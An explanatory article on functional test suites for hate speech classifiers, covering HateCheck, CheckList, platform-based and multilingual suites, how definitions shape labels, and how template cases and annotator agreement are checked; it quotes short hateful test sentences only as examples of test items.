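# Functional test suites for hate speech classifiers: label-preserving edits, label-reversing edits and identity swaps

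## What functional testing is and why a single accuracy figure is not enough

A functional test suite for a hate speech classifier is a collection of short texts with known correct labels, grouped into sets that each test one behaviour, such as recognising a threat or not flagging a neutral mention of a religion. Researchers build these suites because a classifier can get a good overall score and still fail on an ordinary kind of sentence. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a language model from Google, on tweets that annotators had labelled as hateful or not. On tweets set aside from the same collection, the model reached a macro F1 of 70.8 out of 100, near the best results of the time. On 133 sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", it labelled only 17 (12.8%) correctly and called the rest hateful.

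### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A moderation classifier takes a text and returns a label or score indicating whether the text breaks a content rule, here the rule against hate speech. Perspective, a commercial system from Google's Jigsaw unit, returns a percentage for each of several attributes, including "identity attack". Some newer systems also take the rule as input. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested models that receive a text, a question, a list of permitted answers and, optionally, a written definition of hate speech. The models return one of the answers and a score for each option.

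When a classifier outputs a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as hateful. Röttger and colleagues set it at 50% for Perspective. A post that scores 45% stays up at that threshold but comes down if the platform lowers it to 40%. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives (hateful texts labelled harmless) but increases false positives (harmless texts labelled hateful), and raising it does the reverse. Neither change makes the classifier better at telling hateful texts from harmless ones.

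Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. On a collection of posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab, Paschalides and colleagues found that the commercial language model GPT-5.6 Luna had a recall of 94% but a precision of only 49%, while GPT-6 Sol had a recall of 78% and a precision of 64%. The F1 score combines the two ratios into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.64 for Luna and 0.70 for Sol. (Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes.) A reader given only the 0.64 could not tell that about half of the posts Luna flagged were not hateful.

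That matters because false positives and false negatives hurt different people. *HateCheck* points out that a classifier which flags reclaimed slurs, meaning slurs used without hostility by members of the group they were aimed at, penalises the communities that hate speech targets. A classifier that flags counter-speech, meaning replies that quote or refer to hate speech in order to oppose it, works against the people who write those replies. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) adds that speakers whose dialect often triggers removal, including speakers of African-American English, take part less. False negatives leave abuse in front of its targets, and *HateBuffer* (2025) notes that the harm also reaches other viewers who share the targeted identity. After Meta cut back its automatic removals, hateful comments aimed at lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced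 content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. That rise followed a policy decision rather than a classifier's fault, but it gives some idea of the volume.

On a large platform, even a small error rate affects many posts. In an inquiry that began in 2021, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, learned that Meta was then making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board observed that 99% accuracy at that volume would still mean a million mistakes a day. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. These figures cover all of Meta's rules, and they don't show which rules or whose posts account for the mistakes.

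A dispute from November 2026 shows the same gap. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) reports complaints by Meta employees that the company's AI systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up, particularly in languages other than English. Meta answered that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average. Both claims can be true, because the average error rate can fall while errors on one kind of post increase.

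### Why held-out tests flatter

Developers normally measure a classifier by held-out testing. They split a labelled dataset, train the classifier on most of it and score it on the rest. Röttger and colleagues used 80% of their tweets for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. Held-out testing exposes a classifier that has only memorised its examples, but it misses faults that run through the whole dataset, because the test tweets came from the same sources and search terms as the training tweets and the same annotators labelled both.

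Hate speech datasets have such faults because hate is rare. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, and on average 0.7% were hateful. Annotators labelling random posts would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones, so dataset builders usually search for words and topics that tend to bring up abuse.

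Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed how a biased dataset can inflate a classifier's score. In the dataset that researchers then used most, some 16,000 tweets, a large share of the abuse concerned women as football commentators. The words "football" and "commentator" therefore appeared almost only in abusive tweets, and a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets. A simple text classifier reached an F1 of 80.5 when trained and tested on this dataset. Wiegand and colleagues then ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. On five other datasets, the classifier's F1 was between 53 and 62.

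Names of groups can work in the same way as "football", with worse consequences. In another dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts. A classifier that labelled every post containing the word as abusive would be right on nearly four in five of those posts, and about as often on a held-out portion of them, although it would not be detecting abuse.

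Weaker associations can also cause errors. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) describes a comment collection in which about 28% of the comments mentioning "black" were labelled toxic, against about 11% of all comments. The word doesn't determine the label there, but a classifier can learn to raise its score when the word appears. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) cites an early detector that classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. The size of the effect varies widely between groups. The classifiers in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexual people, but only 3% of those that mentioned Buddhists.

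One remedy is to test a classifier on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Scores then usually fall, as the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) found across earlier work. In 2026 experiments by Paschalides and colleagues, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had a macro F1 between 0.80 and 0.82 when its training and test examples came from the same dataset. After training on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, it scored 0.27 on the HateCheck cases. Such a drop is hard to interpret, as they acknowledge, because two datasets differ in their definition of hate, their sources and their annotators all at once.

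A random sample of real posts is an even harder test. Tonneau and colleagues scored publicly available models by average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. The models averaged 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on a representative sample of tweets from one day. Part of that drop occurs because hateful tweets are rarer in the real sample. Ranking tweets at random would earn an average precision roughly equal to the share that are hateful, which is under 1% on an ordinary day and far higher in most academic datasets. Even so, the best model did not exceed 50% in both precision and recall at the same time for any language or country.

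Better test data would correct inflated scores, but a single figure would still combine different kinds of error. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), a comparison of prompted language models, Llama-3 tended to flag harmless texts and Mistral to pass hateful ones, but these opposite tendencies can produce similar overall scores. A stable score can also hide many changes in individual answers. When Paschalides and colleagues added a dataset's own definition to the instructions of one small model, almost one answer in five changed while macro F1 moved by less than a point. Even a very high score can hide uneven errors. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) found two language models with balanced accuracy above 0.95 that still missed more hate against women than identically worded hate against other groups.

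### Black-box testing and CheckList

Software engineers have long used black-box testing to find faults of this kind. The tester specifies what a program should return for a given input, runs the program and compares the actual output with the expected one, without looking at the code. The method suits classifiers because an outsider can apply it to a commercial system whose training data and design are secret. But because the tester does not look inside the system, a failed test locates a fault without identifying its cause. Poor results on negation, for example, could come from a shortage of negated examples in training or from some deeper limit of the model.

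*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general procedure for testing language software, called CheckList. The user draws up a grid whose rows are capabilities the task demands, such as vocabulary, negation, robustness to typing errors or fairness between groups, and whose columns are three types of test. CheckList's examples come mostly from sentiment analysis, which classifies texts as positive or negative, but the test types apply directly to hate speech.

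A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases that all check one behaviour. The idea comes from unit tests, which programmers use to check one small piece of a program. For a hate speech classifier, the set might contain "I love immigrants" and other friendly sentences about groups, all of which the classifier should label harmless. This type of test compares the classifier's output with a gold label, so each case needs a label that the test's writers and annotators consider correct.

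An invariance test makes an edit that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. For example, "My neighbours are Muslim" and "My nieghbours are Muslim" should get the same label. The tester needs no gold label because the test only compares two predictions, an idea that Ribeiro and colleagues took from metamorphic testing in software engineering. They counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

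In a directional expectation test, the edit should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "I can't stand them." to "My new neighbours are immigrants" should not lower the hate score. Again, the tester can check this by comparing two predictions, without knowing the correct label. A directional test can also specify the label the edited text must receive, in which case the tester does need to know the correct one.

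Tests that need no gold labels are easy to run because they work on any real, unlabelled posts; Ribeiro and colleagues ran theirs on tweets to airlines. But a classifier can easily pass them for the wrong reason. One that called every text harmless, always with the same score, would pass both of the neighbour examples above, and it takes cases with gold labels to expose it. The commercial system SiftNinja came close to this when Röttger and colleagues tested it, recognising only 9% of their hateful cases.

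CheckList's results on negation show what functional testing can add to held-out testing. A BERT model trained to judge film reviews was right on 91.5% of the held-out examples that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of simple test sentences built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Reviews that contain a "not" usually contain plenty of other clues to the verdict, which the short test sentences lack.

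Ribeiro and colleagues also checked whether the procedure helps people other than its inventors. They gave 18 practitioners, in three groups of six, two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those working unaided wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they rated worth fixing. Those given CheckList's list of capabilities and its tools for generating cases averaged 13.5 tests and 6.2 bugs. Participants who had only the list averaged 5.5 bugs, so the list seems to account for most of the increase in bugs found. The groups were small, but the difference between working unaided and using CheckList is large. In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team behind a heavily tested commercial sentiment model found many bugs it had not known about.

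Hate speech research already used part of this method in 2018, when Dixon and colleagues filled sentence templates with the names of different groups to see whether a toxicity classifier reacted to the name alone. They did not have annotators check the labels. In 2020, CheckList provided a wider framework that organised tests by capability and test type. Röttger and colleagues then used that framework to build HateCheck, which has 3,728 cases covering 29 behaviours. At least four of five annotators confirmed the gold label for each case. HateCheck was meant to supplement held-out tests on real posts, not replace them.

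## Deciding what counts as hate and which behaviours to test

A tester needs a definition of hate speech before writing any cases, because the definition determines whether an edit changes the correct label. Suppose the tester replaces "Muslims" with "immigrants" in the sentence "Muslims are useless". Under HateCheck's definition both sentences are hateful, so the swap preserves the label, and a classifier that flags only the first is wrong. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads forbids calling people useless because of their religion, but it protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons to insects. Under that policy the swap reverses the label, and a classifier that flags only the first sentence is correct.

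Hate speech has no generally accepted definition. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) note that legal definitions often focus on incitement to violence or crime and give less weight to milder forms, such as calls to exclude a group. They split the concept into ten yes/no questions. The first is whether the text targets someone because of an inherent or protected characteristic. If the answer is no, the text may be abusive, but it isn't hate speech.

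*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* recommends defining hate speech as an attack motivated by characteristics that members of a group share. It advises against basing the definition on "protected groups", because the list of groups varies with culture and law. The recommended wording may be enough for a person judging posts one at a time, but someone filling templates with group names needs a list, and has to decide whether to include veterans or homeless people.

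### HateCheck's definition and three boundary cases

Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members "for being a part of that group". Their list of protected characteristics broadly follows British, American and EU equality law: age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. The test cases cover only seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, so they don't test abuse of people for their age or for being pregnant.

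Under this definition, abuse of an individual is hateful only if group membership is the reason for it. HateCheck therefore labels "You make me sick" non-hateful, but the sentence becomes hateful if a group's name follows "You". "I will hurt you" also counts as non-hateful, although a platform may well remove it under a different rule. YouTube has a separate harassment policy to protect identifiable individuals. A classifier built to catch all abuse will fail these cases even if its platform wants such posts removed. The BERT model that did badly on negation also flagged 72% of the cases that abuse an individual.

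HateCheck also treats abuse of a profession, such as "Artists are parasites to our society", as non-hateful, because occupation is not on its list of protected characteristics. Meta, by contrast, gives occupations some protection when a post mentions them together with a protected characteristic, so an attack on Muslim artists may break its rule where the same attack on artists does not. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* protects veterans, who are not on HateCheck's list.

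Hostility to immigrants is harder to classify. HateCheck's list includes national origin but not immigration status, so Röttger and colleagues file immigrants under national origin and label "I hate immigrants" hateful. A strict reader could argue that the sentence attacks people for having moved, whatever country they came from. Of the two slurs chosen for this group, one targets refugees in general, and only the other, which targets Mexican immigrants, relates to a particular origin. YouTube avoids the problem by listing immigration status separately from nationality. Under Meta's rule, the label depends on how severe the attack is.

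### From 59 candidate behaviours to 29

After settling on a definition, Röttger and colleagues drew up 59 candidate behaviours from two sources. They reviewed earlier research, taking types of hate from published taxonomies and likely weak points from studies of classifiers' errors. The negation tests, for example, came from the error studies.

They also interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations. Most of the organisations monitor and report online hate, and several offer legal help or support to victims. Few interviewees had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate. The interviewers began with open questions about online hate, then asked what moderation systems get wrong and what an ideal system would do.

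Interviewees' most common concern was that moderation systems flag counter-speech. One interviewee explained that speakers avoid legal trouble by presenting a threat as a statement of what ought to happen, or by starting with "I think that". Both tactics became tests. The interviews and the literature review show that each behaviour matters to people who deal with hate speech, but they don't show how common it is on any platform.

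Two exclusion rules then cut the list to 29. The first required every case to be a single piece of English text that a reader could judge without any context, which excluded images, other languages and posts whose meaning depends on a conversation. For example, "They should all leave" might be about refugees or about guests who have stayed too long, and a reader would need the preceding post to know which. HateCheck does test pronouns, but the group they refer to always appears in the same text.

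Second, the correct label had to be clear, so Röttger and colleagues dropped behaviours on which the interviews and the literature showed no broad agreement. They left out humour, which one interviewee called "a value judgment thing", because whether a joke about a group is hateful depends on the values of the person judging it.

The second rule makes a failed test easier to interpret, because disagreement about the right answer can't explain the failure. But it also removes cases that moderators have to decide every day. Meta, for example, allows some otherwise forbidden content if it is satirical. HateCheck does keep reclaimed slurs, although a moderator would often want to know who is speaking before judging one. Interviewees also described abuse that combines two characteristics, such as racist and sexist abuse of black women, but the suite has no tests for it.

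The 29 behaviours, 18 hateful and 11 non-hateful, fall into 11 classes. Five classes contain only hateful cases: derogation, threats, hate expressed through pronouns, hate phrased as a question or opinion, and altered spellings. Three contain only non-hateful cases, namely neutral or positive mentions of a group, counter-speech, and abuse of targets that the definition doesn't protect. The classes for slurs, profanity and negation contain both.

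Röttger and colleagues separated the hateful behaviours as much as they could, so that a failure can be traced to one of them. For instance, they tested slurs and profanity in different sentences. They wrote each harmless case by slightly changing a hateful one, such as turning "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants". Without such contrasts, a classifier could pass the whole suite by flagging every mention of a group.

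### Starting from a platform's rules or a country's laws

A tester can also start from a platform's published rules. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *HateModerate* from the 41 hate speech guidelines that Facebook had in November 2022. They regard published rules as a kind of contract between a platform and its users, and wanted to know whether classifiers comply with it. HateModerate varies the content of hateful statements, with separate sets for comparisons to insects, claims of inferiority, denial of jobs and so on, whereas HateCheck mostly varies their form, such as a question, a negation or a misspelling.

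Graduate students searched existing datasets for hateful examples that matched each guideline. For some guidelines they found almost none. They found three that matched Facebook's ban on offers of services to change a person's sexual orientation. Zheng and colleagues filled such gaps with sentences they wrote or generated with GPT-3, until every guideline had at least 50 hateful examples.

For contrast, the suite includes harmless texts, retrieved for being closest in meaning to the hateful ones, with more generated where needed. These are of four kinds: support for a group, counter-speech, neutral statements, and rude remarks about unprotected targets ("I hate cauliflower"). The suite has 7,704 examples, about 62% of them hateful.

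Zheng and colleagues ran four classifiers on the suite, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation system. On average, the classifiers missed 34% of the hateful examples under the guidelines in Facebook's most severe tier and 59% under those in its third tier. The pattern reversed on the harmless contrasts, with error rates of 47% in the most severe tier and 38% in the third. Most of the classifiers did badly on four guidelines: treating people as objects, offering to change someone's sexual orientation, excluding a group from economic life, and declaring oneself intolerant. HateCheck has no separate test for any of the four, so a classifier could score well on it and still have these gaps.

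A suite tied to one policy goes out of date when the policy changes, and Meta made a major update to its hate speech rule in January 2025 (Meta, 2025). According to its change log, Meta deleted the guideline on declaring oneself intolerant and most of the guideline on objects, two of the four that had been hardest for the classifiers. It also deleted "I hate" and "I can't stand" as examples of forbidden expressions. In the introduction to the current rule, Meta still promises to remove "expressions of contempt or disgust", so it's unclear whether "I hate Muslims", a typical HateCheck case, breaks the rule today. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that adapting their suite to another policy would mean hiring new annotators to find matching examples.

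National law is a third starting point. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) keeps HateCheck's definition but lets the protected groups vary across six Southeast Asian countries. In each country, two local experts in sociology and linguistics consulted the legislation and proposed categories. Religion, ethnicity, and gender or sexual orientation appear for all six countries. Age appears only for Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, people living with HIV only for the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers only for Thailand. The paper's table lists disability for every country except Indonesia, but its text includes disability among the categories shared by all six.

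For languages that have no reclaimed slurs or no innocent words that look like slurs, Ng and colleagues also dropped the corresponding tests. Most of their languages ended up with 22 behaviours instead of 29, so a classifier's overall scores on the English and Thai suites don't measure quite the same thing.

### How definitions change a language model's errors

Older classifiers learn a definition of hate speech from the labels in their training data. A language model can also be given one in its instructions, and the wording affects which mistakes it makes. *A Modular Taxonomy* breaks down 20 definitions from research, platforms, official bodies and chatbots into 14 elements. Some are basic, such as the target of the attack, while others are optional, such as a list of characteristics, a reminder that hate can be implicit, or an exception for attacks on someone's opinions. The paper then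 tests three small open models on HateCheck and two other datasets, with different combinations of these elements in the models' instructions.

Giving models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech did not reliably improve their scores on HateCheck. It raised Flan-T5's macro F1 from 72 to 76 but lowered Mistral's from 79 to 75 and Llama-3's from 85 to 77. The researchers suggest that Llama-3 may have done so well without a definition because it had already seen the test cases in training.

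With a definition, Llama-3 flagged even more harmless texts but missed less hate, while Mistral flagged fewer harmless texts. Without a definition, Mistral was wrong on 35% of the harmless HateCheck texts that most resemble hate. A definition with an exception for attacks on personality, ideas or opinions cut that to 23%, but raised its error rate on hateful texts with altered spellings from 21% to 29%. A definition that instead mentioned implicit hate lowered both error rates, to 28% and 20%.

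In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had language models label posts from five datasets, sometimes using a definition from a different dataset. The models under-flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points under narrow definitions, which required an attack on race, religion or a similar characteristic, and over-flagged by 9 to 13 points under the broadest ones.

Overall accuracy barely reflected this. It stayed between 76% and 83%, and was slightly higher with one borrowed definition than with the right one. The models' stated confidence was no more informative, staying between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had.

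A model given the right definition may still not apply it. Casanova and colleagues found that adding definitions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors models made without them, and a much smaller share of the errors made with high confidence. So a language model that fails a functional test may lack the ability the test checks, or it may be applying a different definition of hate speech from the test's. Casanova and colleagues recommend trying several plausible wordings of a definition and reporting how much the results change, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

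### Can one label serve every platform?

Zheng and colleagues' argument for platform-specific tests is also an objection to HateCheck, because a label that is right for one platform may be wrong for another. Röttger and colleagues had already reduced this problem by following equality law and leaving out contested behaviours. But Meta and YouTube still have different rules on immigrants and veterans, and Meta's rule on plain statements of hatred has since diverged from HateCheck.

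One reply is that testers can keep the texts and change the labels. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) did this with HateCheck in *Classification is a RAG problem*. HateCheck suits this because most of its cases come from templates and each is labelled with the group it targets. They first refilled the templates with three groups that many policies don't protect: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). This gave 460 cases per group, of which 354 were hateful if the policy protected that group. Then they removed one group at a time from the policy and relabelled its 354 hateful cases as harmless.

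They tested a system from their own company, Contextual AI, which looks up the relevant passages of a written policy before classifying a text. It correctly labelled 97% to 99% of the cases about the exempted group. On the relabelled suite, removing protection from furries also reduced the system's detection of attacks on Trump voters from 94% to 86%, although the policy still protected Trump voters.

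The same experiments show how much a score depends on which groups a platform's policy protects. Perspective's F1 for identity attacks was 0.85 on the original HateCheck and 0.14 on the three added groups. That is a serious failure if the policy protects those groups, but if it doesn't, Perspective correctly labelled most of the attacks it let through.

Relabelling is easy when only the list of protected groups changes. Willats and colleagues count 357 cases that target immigrants among HateCheck's 2,563 hateful cases, and a platform that gives immigrants no protection could relabel all of them in one step. Meta's partial protection is harder to apply, because HateCheck's behaviours don't match Meta's levels of severity. HateCheck's test for dehumanisation includes both "are a pest", which resembles the comparisons to insects that Meta prohibits against immigrants, and "are scum", which could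 pass for an ordinary insult that Meta permits. Someone would have to go through the templates one by one to separate such cases.

Some rules also depend on facts that a short text doesn't contain. Meta tolerates certain curses against a gender after a romantic break-up, for example, so a tester would have to drop those cases or write the break-up into the text. No single set of labels suits every platform, but testers can reuse the same texts for many platforms if they record the policy and date each set of labels was made for.

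### Turning a policy clause into tests

One short clause in YouTube's policy forbids dehumanising people on the basis of their protected group status by calling them subhuman or comparing them to "animals, insects, pests, disease, or any other non-human entity". A text breaks the clause only if it makes such a comparison, aims it at people and does so because of a protected characteristic. Each contrast in the table removes one of these conditions or rejects the comparison, while keeping as much of the wording as possible. [IDENTITY] stands for any group on YouTube's list of protected groups, which includes immigrants and veterans but not landlords.

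| Behaviour | Hateful case | Non-hateful contrast | Why the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison to a pest | "[IDENTITY] are pests." | "Landlords are pests." | The policy does not protect occupations. |
| Comparison to a disease | "[IDENTITY] are a disease." | "[IDENTITY] are curing a disease." | The sentence no longer compares people to a disease. |
| Attack on one person as a member of a group | "You're an animal, like all [IDENTITY]." | "You're an animal." | The insult has no link to a protected group, though the harassment policy may apply. |
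| Dehumanisation through negation | "[IDENTITY] are not human." | "[IDENTITY] are not pests." | The negation now rejects the comparison. |
| Endorsement of someone else's comparison | "People are right to call [IDENTITY] pests." | "People are wrong to call [IDENTITY] pests." | The speaker condemns the comparison, which YouTube may allow. |

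## Writing the test cases and checking their labels

To test a behaviour such as "hate phrased as a question", someone must write sentences that show it and check that other people agree on their labels. Röttger and colleagues wrote HateCheck's cases by hand, and the cases average about nine words. They varied the vocabulary and sentence structure within each behaviour because earlier research had suggested that sets of very similar cases give unstable results.

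They wrote 406 cases one at a time, including sentences that mention no group, such as one in which someone swears about forgotten keys. The other 3,495 came from 460 templates. The template "I hate [IDENTITY]" produces seven cases, one for each group in the suite, and some templates have a slot for a slur instead. Templates save work, but their main advantage is that every group appears in the same sentences. If a classifier catches "I hate Muslims" and misses "I hate women", the difference can't be due to the rest of the sentence. But a badly worded template spoils all its cases, and seven cases from one template are weaker evidence than seven sentences written separately.

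Most cases also have secondary labels for the group that the text mentions and, if the text is hateful, whether it attacks the whole group or individuals. Testers need these labels to break down the results.

### How HateCheck's annotators checked the labels

Röttger and colleagues trained ten annotators and gave each about 2,000 cases at random, so that exactly five people judged every case. The annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. This statistic measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

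κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Five annotators form ten pairs. If all five call a text hateful, all ten pairs agree, but if one dissents, only six do. Observed agreement is the average share of agreeing pairs over all cases. Chance agreement is what we would expect from annotators who label at random but call 68% of texts hateful, the share in HateCheck's first draft. Two of them would agree with a probability of 0.68² + 0.32², or about 0.56. A kappa of 0.93 therefore means that roughly 97% of real pairs agreed. The figure is this high partly because the suite leaves out disputed behaviours.

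Kappa measures agreement across the whole suite, so it doesn't identify individual doubtful cases. To find those, Röttger and colleagues required at least four of five annotators to confirm each label. Of the 3,901 cases first written, 3,879 passed and 22 failed. They removed the 22 and every other case from the same templates, 173 in total, which left 3,728.

Dropping whole templates keeps the groups balanced. Suppose annotators confirm a sentence as hateful for six groups but split over the seventh. If the tester deletes only the seventh case, that group has fewer hateful cases, and comparisons between groups no longer use the same sentences. Dropping whole templates removed 151 cases from HateCheck that had passed, but the finished suite has exactly 421 cases from identity templates for each group. A second reason, which Röttger and colleagues don't give, is that a sentence is probably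 less clear than its writer thought if people's judgement of it depends on which group fills the slot.

Annotators could also flag a case as unrealistic, for example because it made no sense. They flagged only 23 cases, none more than once, so Röttger and colleagues kept them all. The small number of flags shows that the sentences are intelligible English, but not that they resemble what people post.

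### One template from slot to finished cases

The template "I'd rather die than date [IDENTITY]" belongs to HateCheck's test for implicit derogation, which means contempt expressed without an openly abusive description. The plural names of HateCheck's seven groups all fit the slot. A singular version, "date a [IDENTITY]", would be ungrammatical for some groups, because "immigrant" needs "an" and "disabled" needs a noun after it. The simplest solution is to fill the slot with the whole phrase, including the article.

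Other languages need more kinds of slot. In German, a Jewish man is "der Jude" as the subject of a sentence and "den Juden" as its direct object. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) therefore used separate placeholders for gender, number and grammatical case. Vietnamese nouns often follow a classifier, a short word that depends on the type of noun. Ng and colleagues' annotators for SEAHateCheck found that some classifiers written into the Vietnamese templates sounded wrong before certain group names.

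A native speaker notices such errors at once, but a grammatical sentence whose meaning has changed is harder to spot. "I'd rather die than date women" could come from someone describing their own sexual orientation, with no contempt for women. HateCheck's annotators must still have read it as hateful, because the template is in the final suite. The Vietnamese version failed for a different reason. SEAHateCheck's protected groups in Vietnam include age groups, and annotators found the template unsuitable for terms related to children. Refusing to date a child is right, not hateful, so inserting such a term reverses the label.

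To catch these problems, Ng and colleagues had three native speakers label each sampled case as hateful, non-hateful or nonsensical, and flag it if the phrasing was unnatural or the meaning depended on missing context. The researchers then sorted the cases by template and by group term, and discussed with the annotators any set that had many flags or disagreements. Sorting both ways helps to locate the fault, because a template that causes trouble with every group term is probably badly worded, but if one term causes trouble in many templates, the term is more likely the problem.

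The discussions revealed problems that the labels alone would not have explained. Some Thai slurs were too mild to make a sentence hateful, while some supposedly harmless Thai sentences had an aggressive tone. In Indonesian, one common word sounded too formal to speakers from Jakarta but not to those from Surabaya. The sentiment of templates about government also depended on the group.

A tester could avoid implausible fillings by listing the groups that suit each template. But the groups would then no longer appear in identical sets of sentences, which was the main reason for using templates.

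### Adapting a suite to other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* covers Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. For each language, native speakers with experience of hate speech research or annotation wrote the cases. They started from the English cases but could replace idioms, slurs and swear words with local equivalents. They also chose seven groups to suit each setting. Lower-caste people, for instance, appear only in Hindi. The suite has 36,582 cases, about 89% of them from templates. Because the sentences aren't literal translations, a classifier's scores in two of the languages aren't strictly comparable.

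Three annotators judged every case, and they disagreed more than HateCheck's annotators had. The language experts reviewed the disputes and concluded that the annotators had mostly failed to apply the guidelines, for example by labelling plainly hateful slurs as non-hateful. The team therefore removed no cases, whereas HateCheck had treated disagreement as a sign of a bad case. Keeping the disputed cases is defensible when annotators are supposed to follow a written definition rather than their own opinion, but it meant that the people who wrote the cases also settled the disputes about them. The team published every annotator's label and marked the cases where the majority disagreed with the gold label, so anyone who prefers a stricter rule can apply one.

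*SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) relied more on machine translation. It covers Malay, Tamil, Mandarin and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The Mandarin templates came from Multilingual HateCheck. ChatGPT and Google Translate drafted many of the others, and at least two bilingual translators per language corrected the drafts. For Malay, the translators accepted 454 machine translations, wrote 209 templates themselves and dropped 8. In one English template, the speaker tells the target to go away forever, using a swear word with no direct Malay equivalent. The translators substituted a phrase meaning roughly "die forever". This kept the hostility but changed the meaning from a dismissal to a wish for death. Such a substitution can change what the case tests even when the label remains correct.

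The templates produced 21,152 cases. Annotators checked 10,926 of them, and Ng and colleagues removed any case that had no majority label or whose majority label differed from the template's. This rule removed 13% of the annotated Tamil cases but only 2.5% of the Mandarin ones. Agreement was about equally low in both languages, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for Tamil and 0.68 for Mandarin. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The difference in removals came from the number of annotators. Tamil had two per case, so a single disagreement removed the case. Mandarin had three, and two outvoted the third on 511 cases, or 18% of the Mandarin cases checked. The number of surviving cases is therefore little evidence of their quality unless one also knows the rule for keeping them.

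Both alphas were just above 0.667, a common minimum, but low agreement is normal in this field. Annotators of HateXplain, a dataset of real posts that SGHateCheck used to train classifiers, reached only 0.46, although they had more than two labels to choose from.

For SEAHateCheck, Ng and colleagues prepared 655 templates each for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They generated the Indonesian templates with GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 27 human translations, and two native speakers edited the output line by line. For the other three languages, local experts first checked one template per behaviour for cultural fit. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o translated 100 more using these as examples, then translated the rest using examples from those 100. Two translators per language chose between the versions, edited them or wrote their own. It made sense for experts to check the first few templates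 because errors in them could have spread to the later ones.

SEAHateCheck also set a stricter standard for its "gold" cases, the template-based cases that people have checked. A case qualified only if all three annotators agreed with the template's label and none flagged it as unnatural or dependent on context.

### Cases written by a language model

SEAHateCheck has a second set of cases, called "silver", that the language model SEA-LION wrote. Ng and colleagues gave the model three to five gold cases for one behaviour and one group, and asked for ten more in a casual local style. This produced 19,802 cases in the suite's four languages and 12,561 in the languages of SGHateCheck. The silver cases are longer and more colloquial than the gold ones. They also took far less work to check, because annotators looked at only 100 per language.

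For silver cases, annotators also judged whether the text shows the behaviour it is supposed to test. The last column of the table gives the average score for this function match. Each score appears to be the share of yes answers among 300 judgements, from three annotators on 100 cases. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha for the hateful or non-hateful label, and the quality rate is the share of cases that met the suite's standard.

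| Language | Gold: agreement | Gold: quality rate | Silver: agreement | Silver: quality rate | Silver: function match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Tagalog | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Thai | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Vietnamese | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Malay | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Singlish | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
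| Tamil | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Mandarin | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

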